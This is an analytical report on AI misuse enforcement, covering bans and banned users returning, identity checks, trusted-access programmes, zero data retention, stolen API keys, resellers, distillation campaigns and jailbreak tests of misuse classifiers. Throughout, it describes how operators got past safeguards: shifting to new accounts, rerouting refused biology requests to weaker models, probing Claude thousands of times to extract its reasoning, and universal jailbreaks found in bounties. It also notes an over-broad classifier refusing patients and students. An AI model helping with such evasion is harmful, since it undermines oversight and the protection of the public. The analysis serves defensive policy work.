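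The operator was back within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities, and its customers could still reach Claude through other companies' services. It also changed the platform to send biology requests to rival models with looser safeguards, and Claude wrote much of the code for that change. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit the written results. Anthropic is still banning accounts from this cluster as it detects them.

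This is the best-documented case in any of the reports of what happened after a ban, and the ban did little, delaying an operator with customers to serve by only a matter of days. The classifier worked better. It stopped the grant application, and after the ban the operator rerouted biology requests because it expected Claude to refuse them. However, a refusal from Claude matters less once the operator can send the request elsewhere.

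The second case turned out better because the safeguards limited the help a researcher could get, though they did not keep the researcher out. The researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of request, and all the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic examined the conversations in detail and judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a more capable model would have given.

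That kind of protection lasts only while the least guarded models stay weak. Anthropic gave them lighter safeguards because earlier tests had shown that such models were well below the level needed to help an expert with dangerous research. If the cheap models of a later generation reach that level, they will need the stronger classifiers too.

In the third case, a user reached Opus 5, a much stronger model, through a reseller's relay shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, the model drafted a whole grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity is equally useful for strengthening one.

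The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher, whose stated goal was to develop painkillers, catalogued venom molecules and built a system for designing new ones. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The work went ahead largely unhindered, which Anthropic says was intentional. It built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and that purpose does not cover new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons.

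In May 2026 Anthropic banned the users in both toxin cases for working from unsupported regions, not because it had found their research dangerous. A scientist with the same project in a supported country might have kept the account, which suggests that in this field Anthropic can enforce a rule about location more easily than a rule about harm.

Anthropic concedes that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harms, because it can't reliably infer a user's intent. The company now thinks that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities. It sees the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get round its access controls, not as a sign that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

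### Return after a ban

Other banned users have come back. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that large scam centres "very often" respond to disruption by trying to restart, with some changes to avoid detection. OpenAI had just banned a Russian influence operation called "Stop News" for the second time in a year. After returning, the operation made fewer images and more video scripts, and it used other companies' tools to produce the videos. Another operator that OpenAI banned in 2024 later used Claude, where Anthropic caught it.

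Some users prepare for bans. A person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects this person to try again and has built detection around their habits rather than their accounts. None of the companies publishes how often banned users return, so readers cannot tell whether quick returns like the biology platform's are normal or whether Anthropic chose that case because it was striking.

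Banned users who return do not always do harm. The main X account of the revived "Stop News" had 172 followers, and none of its own posts had more than four retweets. Its most successful video drew about 63,000 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone cited or reshared the videos. Repeated bans may be enough for an operation like this, even if they never end it.

Other users carry on without the hosted model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Some weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and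 Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers. The campaign seems to have failed for reasons other than the refusal. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, and the posts that OpenAI found had hardly any readers.

A ban also leaves in place whatever the user has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers roughly 25 million SIM cards and runs on the customer's premises with a local AI model, and Anthropic concedes that banning the consultant did not affect it. In northern Yemen, a group developing guided rockets used Claude to write guidance software. Safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time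 Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude. In both cases the ban stopped further help, which matters for software that needs maintenance, but it came too late to prevent the tools from being built.

### Whether attackers still follow old playbooks

How much a ban hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker was using AI for. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and found that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working. In the report's hacking cases, it found no evidence of new tactics or that its models had given anyone novel offensive capabilities. Many requests fell in a "gray zone", such as translating text or fixing code, where only the context shows whether the purpose is bad.

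Google tells a different story in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series named after the Google Threat Intelligence Group. Its evidence is broader than the other companies'. As CyberInsider explains, the September 2026 issue draws on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated for victims and on Google's tracking of hacking groups, as well as on activity that Google detected on its own platforms. Google can therefore see attacks in which the attacker used another company's model. The series has moved steadily towards autonomy, while the other reports put more stress on continuity:

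| Date | Company | Main finding on how attackers use AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | They fit it into existing workflows |
| November 2025 | Google | They go beyond productivity gains and use new AI-enabled malware in live operations |
| February 2026 | Google | They gain productivity in reconnaissance, deception and malware writing |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | They combine it with websites, social media accounts and sometimes other AI models |
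| May 2026 | Google | They apply it on an "industrial scale" |
| September 2026 | Google | They move from prompting models to autonomous operations |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | They carry out familiar attacks with far less labour |
| November 2026 | Google | They increasingly deploy frameworks in which several AI agents work on their own |

For fraud and influence operations, the view that people use AI to carry out old methods has held up. The Cambodian network that OpenAI banned in 2026 combined romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams, and it followed the sequence OpenAI had described in earlier cases of making contact, stirring up emotion and demanding money. Anthropic's main fraud case, a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps, involved no new technique either, but AI increased the volume. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas running on Claude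 talked to at least 25,000 people, most of whom presumably thought they were talking to a human.

Posting in volume helps propagandists less, because they need an audience. OpenAI traced six tweets that a Russian operation had generated with a single prompt and posted from different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 from an account with 827. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts, likely Chinese, that criticised American data centres and tariffs. Most of their posts got little or no visible response. Anthropic found the same in most of its influence cases, except where operators already had radio stations or state news channels to broadcast what Claude wrote.

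In hacking, the October 2025 view that AI gives attackers nothing new no longer holds. Larsen, in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, reports that Google had for the first time found criminals using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes they developed with AI. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, that automated its search for flaws in network equipment. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Attackers still rely on familiar methods, such as stealing passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched equipment, and Anthropic says that no operation in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique.

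The larger change is that attacks take less time and fewer people. A criminal group in Google's September report used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic banned, went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic thinks campaigns like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is still an efficiency gain, as National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* says of Google's findings. But when one person can do the work of a team, many more people can carry out attacks, and smaller victims become worth attacking. People still choose the targets, review the results and turn what they steal into money.

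Bans should hurt attackers more as they come to depend on AI, provided they can't switch to an equivalent model. A hacker whose whole operation runs on Claude loses far more with the account than a fraudster who uses ChatGPT to correct spelling. But an AI-run theft that takes three hours can be over before a human reviewer has opened the file. Only refusals and classifiers are fast enough to stop it, and a ban serves mainly to prevent the next one.

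### What bans achieve

The best argument for bans is that some happen in time. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and Anthropic banned the agency before the sites had built a real audience. In June 2026 the company banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. The surveillance case is stronger evidence for bans, since most propaganda sites fail to find readers anyway.

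Companies also improve their filters when they ban users. In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, within about a month, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical indicators with partners. These measures may have stopped other attackers who never appear in a report, but they did not end this type of crime on Claude. The following year, the ShinyHunters affiliates stole and extorted on a larger scale, taking more than a terabyte of data from one technology company.

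Warnings can reduce the damage even when the ban is late. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and industry partners. A company that knows about a break-in can shut the intruder out, replace stolen passwords and tell its customers, none of which happens automatically when the intruder loses a Claude account. Warnings also help other AI companies. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for conversations, suggested replies and pictures, and each provider would have seen only its own harmless-looking part if Anthropic had not told the others what it had found.

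The investigations also produce intelligence that governments may have no other way to get. OpenAI learned from the Chinese law-enforcement user about a whole programme of harassment against dissidents, including forged documents and a fake obituary for a living activist. In the biology case, Anthropic got a clearer picture of the platform's purpose from what the operator did after returning. A company can learn more by letting a suspect continue, but it is then knowingly supplying the suspect.

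Unlike withdrawing a model, a ban also preserves everyone else's use, including use that protects people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. Withdrawal would also stop the company from observing its malicious users, some of whom would switch to models that nobody monitors. Many still prefer hosted models. OpenAI noted the irony that two likely Chinese operations had used American AI to write their attacks on American AI, although other Chinese operators were already running their own open-weight models.

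## Identity checks and trusted access, and how they are evaded

How long a ban keeps someone out depends on how hard it is to get another account. Since providers don't usually check identity documents, a banned user may need little more than a new email address and another way to pay.

Anthropic can require account holders to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans those who fail. Anthropic asks anyone verifying for an organisation to provide their own photo ID and the organisation's legal name, address and registration number.

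Checking the identity of only those customers who look suspicious spares most people an intrusive check, but it misses anyone who avoids looking suspicious. A registration number proves that a company exists, but not who controls it.

### Who gets the restricted models

OpenAI runs a trusted access programme for security work, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber and now called Daybreak. In April 2026 the company planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

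Daybreak has two tiers, and members of both get fewer refusals on security questions. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for authorised attack testing and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device needed to log in, which makes it harder for a thief to take over a vetted account. Organisations describe their security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI then weighs the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve other people's security. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval, and members may not resell their access or build it into products for customers.

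The conditions tighten as the models get stronger. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red to get fewer on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Even Red organisations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, and can reach it through the API only from approved network addresses.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Blue access from the people affected and told them to apply again. It has not explained the fault, but its response suggests that some people had been given access without a proper check.

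Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. If Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone, Mozilla would have had to find those flaws some other way.

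Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5's successors, including Mythos 5.2 of November 2026, as open only to approved partners. The public gets Fable, which runs on the same underlying model with more safeguards, so Mythos and Fable differ more in access than in ability.

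### What zero data retention hides

Vetting establishes who a user is, but the provider has to inspect their traffic to learn what they do afterwards. Many corporate customers don't want that. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request.

Classifiers still run on this traffic, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing checks for such customers judge each interaction on its own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from an honest administrator, but together they might be preparation for a break-in.

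A system that keeps no record of past requests also can't detect retries. This undermines earlier calculations, which assumed that an attacker who keeps failing will eventually lose the account.

Malicious users have exploited zero-retention access. The covert platform that served virologists sent its traffic through a zero-retention service to hide the content. After Anthropic's ban, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners that also had zero retention.

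Anthropic responded by keeping data from use of its strongest models for 30 days. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read a stored conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and each viewing goes into a log that reviewers cannot alter.

In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not adopt such a rule, and about a week later it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across interactions that stay on the customer's own systems or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a suspected problem. Two weeks after that, Anthropic announced the system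 described earlier, which leaves data with customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presents this as a retreat that followed both OpenAI's move and customers' complaints.

The new systems may detect misuse as well as central storage did. But Anthropic had called its rule essential, and the interim exemption for eligible customers suggests that competition can weaken access controls. Anthropic's design sends alarms to the customer's own staff, which works if an intruder has stolen an employee's login but much less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse, whereas OpenAI at least receives a signal it can act on.

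### Stolen keys and resellers

An API key is a secret code that lets software use a customer's account. A thief who has a key doesn't need to pass an identity check, because the customer has already passed one.

The extortionists affiliated with ShinyHunters stole AI keys from companies they broke into and used the keys to run further attacks. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and probed another firm. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations used only stolen keys for a month, and the traffic blended into that of the keys' owners. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and makes the activity appear under somebody else's name.

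Anthropic says that thieves took these keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's own systems. Companies often leave keys exposed in public code or in apps, and criminals constantly search for them. Stricter checks at sign-up would not help. Zero retention also removes the stored traffic that Anthropic relies on to spot such intruders.

Resellers also undermine identity checks, by selling access to people who could not pass one. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 malicious people could never pass a check and 400 always could. If one of the 400 resells access, the other 600 can buy it, and the check stops nobody until the provider finds the reseller. Organisation accounts offer limited protection against this. The studio behind the fake dating apps relied on resellers and held many throwaway organisations.

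Buying access from a reseller is also risky. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access, secretly gave customers a different model, and stole customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. Fear of such scams may deter some buyers, but the stolen credentials replenish the supply of resold access.

Document checks are harder to beat than a sign-up form, but criminals have beaten them elsewhere. Another group in Anthropic's report used automation to pass identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces, then stored the accounts for later. It also hijacked accounts that victims had just verified with genuine documents. Anthropic does not report that anyone has beaten its own checks in these ways, though someone has probably tried.

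### The distillation campaigns

The largest test of access controls so far has come from AI companies trying to copy a competitor's model. Anthropic does not sell to China, so a Chinese laboratory that wants to distil Claude has to get past Anthropic's controls millions of times. These attempts show how well bans and identity checks hold against a determined opponent, although copying a model is not misuse in the sense of deliberate harm.

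Between its first disclosure in February 2026 and its September report, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. For five of them it gave figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
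| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

At its peak, the Alibaba operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same reseller networks.

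Spreading requests over thousands of accounts makes each account look ordinary. Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. That averages fewer than six a day for each of its 5,380 accounts, which is light use even for one person. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts and act against all its accounts together.

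MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which led Anthropic to conclude that its purpose was to harvest conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account that could be banned.

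Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in accusing them. But by giving these figures, it also admits that its controls let through well over 100 million exchanges from people it had meant to exclude.

It is less clear what this implies for other kinds of misuse. Few criminals have Alibaba's money or engineers, and a lone extortionist would struggle to replace 5,000 accounts, although he could buy access through the same reseller networks. But distillation is about as conspicuous as misuse gets, and someone who wants a few dozen answers about a pathogen leaves much less evidence.

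Safeguards on the model itself worked better than bans, but persistent users got past them too. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude's defences blocked the vast majority, but the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models, starting with Fable. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu gave up on it. Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

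This protected Fable, but at best it only partly limited the spread of hacking abilities, because Zhipu went on to collect material elsewhere, some of it from Anthropic's own older model. A company can fix part of this problem by guarding its older models as strictly as its newer ones, which would cause more false refusals, but it can't fix its competitors' safeguards.

### Whether narrow access holds

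Models that only a few vetted partners can use have a better record. Anthropic has observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It also describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. The group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get that access, all of which failed.

The absence of known attempts on Mythos has several possible explanations, and isn't enough to show which is right. Distillation takes an enormous number of exchanges, which would stand out among a few dozen partners, so the laboratories may have been deterred because they thought an attempt was hopeless. They may also have had no need of Mythos, because Opus was on open sale and gave them much of what they wanted. Or an attempt through a partner's stolen credentials may have gone unnoticed.

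The criminal group's failure is better evidence because the group tried hard. It was good at stealing customers' keys, but a stolen key gives access only to the models its owner is allowed to use. As long as very few customers have access to a model, most stolen keys won't work for it. However, this was only one group, and it is known only because Anthropic caught it.

Outsiders have gained access to a restricted model. On 21 April 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a report that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when the story came out. The group had reportedly not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it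 was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also assumed that China already had the model. The only evidence he offered for this was how easily a chat group had got in.

How much the leak matters depends on the threat. A handful of intruders could hardly have copied Mythos by distillation without drawing attention, so narrow access remains a strong defence against distillation. But if the threat is a person who needs only one dangerous answer, letting in even a few intruders is a failure. Vetting companies also does little to stop someone dishonest or careless inside one.

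Anthropic kept Mythos off the market, which is a partial hold on release. The good record therefore shows that withholding a model from nearly everyone keeps most attackers away from it, but it is little evidence about whether identity checks can protect a model on open sale. OpenAI's Daybreak, with its thousands of individual members, will be a better test, because each added member is another person who might leak or lose control of their access.

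### Lessons from banks and cloud providers

Banks have much longer experience with KYC rules. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) reviews 33 studies of technology used against money laundering and terrorist financing. International standards require a bank to verify who its client is, find out who ultimately owns a corporate client, and understand what the relationship is for. Software then monitors the transactions, analysts examine the alerts, and the bank must report whatever it can't explain to a national financial intelligence unit.

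AI companies have copied parts of the system banks use. Anthropic might have had a better chance of catching MiniMax's shell company if it had investigated its customers' ownership, as banks must. AI companies also have no counterpart to the financial intelligence unit, which can connect reports from many banks. The closest equivalent is the voluntary sharing of information through the Frontier Model Forum.

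The banks' results are not especially encouraging. False alarms remain a central problem in transaction monitoring, and El Harras and Salahddine cite research in which conventional screening software was not good enough at deciding which transactions to block. Legal requirements have not made the system reliable either. Danske Bank, for example, was fined $2 billion for failures at its Estonian branch.

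Nearly two thirds of the studies are quantitative, for example measuring how accurately a program flags suspicious transactions. This accuracy doesn't show how much laundering KYC rules intercept or deter. To work that out, researchers would need to know how much goes undetected, which banks can't count, just as AI companies can't count the misusers they miss. AI companies can therefore copy banks' procedures, but they can't use banking to estimate how often those procedures would succeed.

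Money is also easier to police than an AI model's answers, because a launderer has to keep moving funds through accounts that a bank can freeze. A bank that discovers the laundering late may still recover some of the money, but an AI company cannot take back answers by banning the user who already received them.

KYC rules for cloud computing could reach people the model companies never see, such as someone who rents chips to run an open-weight model. In the United States these rules are still limited. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that as of July 2026 US export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing. In some cases a licence may still be needed, for example when an American helps train a model knowing that it will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in certain embargoed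 countries. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to advanced chips more broadly.

For companies that sell chips, Avellar and Grunewald recommend enhanced KYC checks in high-risk cases, including automated searches of corporate records for hidden owners. They rate the effectiveness of these checks as "medium". The checks screen buyers before a sale but do not monitor them afterwards, and a sufficiently complex ownership structure can defeat them. They give only a "low" rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business. Avellar and Grunewald still think imperfect checks are worthwhile if they make evasion more expensive.

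Some people will spend a lot of money to evade checks. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included dummy servers with serial-number stickers to show inspectors, and one of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

These weaknesses affect a halt as well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train a model, and lists KYC checks on buyers of computing power among the means of enforcing it. KYC is thus a component of the pause, and a government that can't identify who is behind a shell company would have trouble enforcing either. A pause does have one advantage, which is that the largest training runs need huge clusters of chips, and these are much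 harder to hide than a few thousand accounts.

### Who bears the cost

Identity checks require people to trust a company with their documents. When Anthropic introduced them, TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says that its contractor, Persona, holds the images, that it uses them only for verification and compliance, and that it does not train models on them. It will hand over the data when the law requires it. The risk is small for most users but could be serious for a dissident or a journalist's source, who may have good reasons not to want their passport linked to a record of their questions.

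Independent security researchers lose some access as well as privacy. However skilled they are, they cannot apply for Daybreak Red without an organisation, and OpenAI's support staff can neither overturn nor explain a failed identity verification. Researchers without access can use weaker models or accept the ordinary refusals on the strongest ones. An attacker with a stolen key faces the same refusals but does not have to apply or verify an identity.

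Access rules most hurt people in excluded countries, who can't qualify whatever their purpose. A scientist doing civilian research there has to use Claude through a reseller, who may steal their credentials or sell their conversations.

Even allies of the United States depend on American companies' decisions. European organisations began to receive OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026, and Cole (2026), in *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?*, asks whether such access will make them more resilient or merely add a new dependency. Withdrawing the models would at least treat everyone alike, but the defenders who now have access would lose it.

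## Tests of classifiers against jailbreaks

Someone who buys access from a reseller or steals an API key avoids the identity check, but their requests still go through the same classifiers as everyone else's. Classifiers are therefore the main defence against users whom the provider wrongly trusts. They are also easier to test than bans or identity checks, because a developer can hire people to attack them and count how often they succeed.

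### How a misuse classifier works

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version. A language model uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, some harmful and some harmless, and Anthropic trains the classifier to tell them apart. The researchers varied the wording of the examples and added a lot of harmless text to reduce false refusals. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks to learn from.

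The first version used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it, so that it could cut the answer off partway. Some answers look harmless without the request, and neither classifier checked the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. It resisted attacks better but needed about 50% more computing power.

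To bring the cost down, they added a probe, which reads the internal activity of the guarded model itself. As a model processes each token (a word or part of one), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe turns these into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activations, w is the weights the probe has learned for them, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. To stop a single odd word from triggering a refusal, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training and use a similar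 running average in operation.

The finished system works in two stages. The probe screens all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight, and blocks the exchange if the total is over a threshold. It blocks about 0.05% of all traffic, so it allows more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe sends to the classifier.

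In tests on past jailbreak attempts, the errors of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. This is encouraging because layers of defence add much less protection when they fail on the same attacks. But both were trained on essentially the same examples, so an attack unlike any of them could still get past both.

### What the threshold costs honest users

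Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. Because legitimate requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a false-refusal rate of 0.05% can mean many legitimate requests are refused.

Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others will stop 950 malicious exchanges and about 50,000 honest ones, so about 98% of the exchanges it blocks are honest. An honest person who sends 5,000 requests a year can expect two or three false refusals and has a 92% chance of at least one. A provider that banned people after a single blocked request would soon lose most of its regular customers.

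If the provider lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99% of malicious exchanges, and the false-refusal rate rises to 0.38%, the classifier will stop 40 more malicious exchanges a day. It will also block another 330,000 honest ones, more than 8,000 for each extra malicious exchange it stops. That might be acceptable if the 40 exchanges concern a pathogen, but it would be absurd if they were requests for phishing emails.

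The average also obscures differences between users. False refusals fall mostly on people whose work or questions come close to the forbidden subject, so a novelist may never see one while a virologist sees several a day. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, the people affected included patients trying to understand lab results and students learning biology. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which in its tests cut biology-related fallbacks (flagged requests passed to a weaker model) by about 85%. Unless the change also increased the number of dangerous requests let through, most of the earlier fallbacks had been unnecessary.

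### The weapons experiments

Anthropic's first large experiments, in 2024 and early 2025, used questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an automated test, Sharma and colleagues sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by nearly a quarter.

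In an earlier bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report weaknesses, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single one that would get all ten forbidden questions answered. Nobody earned the full $15,000 reward, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for about a week, with eight questions. An estimated 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people followed, and four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

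The two efforts took a similar number of hours but had opposite results. The prototype's strictness probably explains part of the difference, but luck may too, since a single inventive participant can change the outcome.

For the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues again recruited attackers through a bounty programme and gave them eight weapons questions. Language models graded the answers against a marking scheme. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

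| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks that got all eight answered | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the design with the probe and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic also ran this design in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to measure its effect on honest users. The design used less than a twentieth as much compute as the separate request and answer classifiers.

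The savings are more certain than the gain in security. If the rate had stayed the same as for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have been expected to produce three or four high-risk breaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The zeros also need careful interpretation, because skilled attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

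A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks of the kind that got past the older classifiers, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. An attacker who succeeds may therefore get worse help than an honest user, and may not be able to tell. Cunningham and colleagues infer from the gap between the two results that attackers can probably find other jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

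The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing frontier models, up to late 2025. The institute is a government body and does not sell models itself. It found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement according to UKTN (2025). Protection still varied substantially between developers and between types of misuse, according to techUK.

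A spy agency can spend several hours on a jailbreak much more easily than a curious teenager can. Several hours is also far less than the 1,736 hours that participants in Anthropic's bounty program spent without success. The institute may have tested weaker systems, but its staff are specialists who have broken many models before, and an hour of their work is probably worth many hours of a newcomer's.

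### Tests of the Fable models

With Fable 5, the main concern moved to hacking. The cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, use the two-stage design described above. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks from its own automated red team. Anthropic gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

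The table combines results for Fable 5, as SC Media reported them, with those in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Attacker | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on particular tasks |
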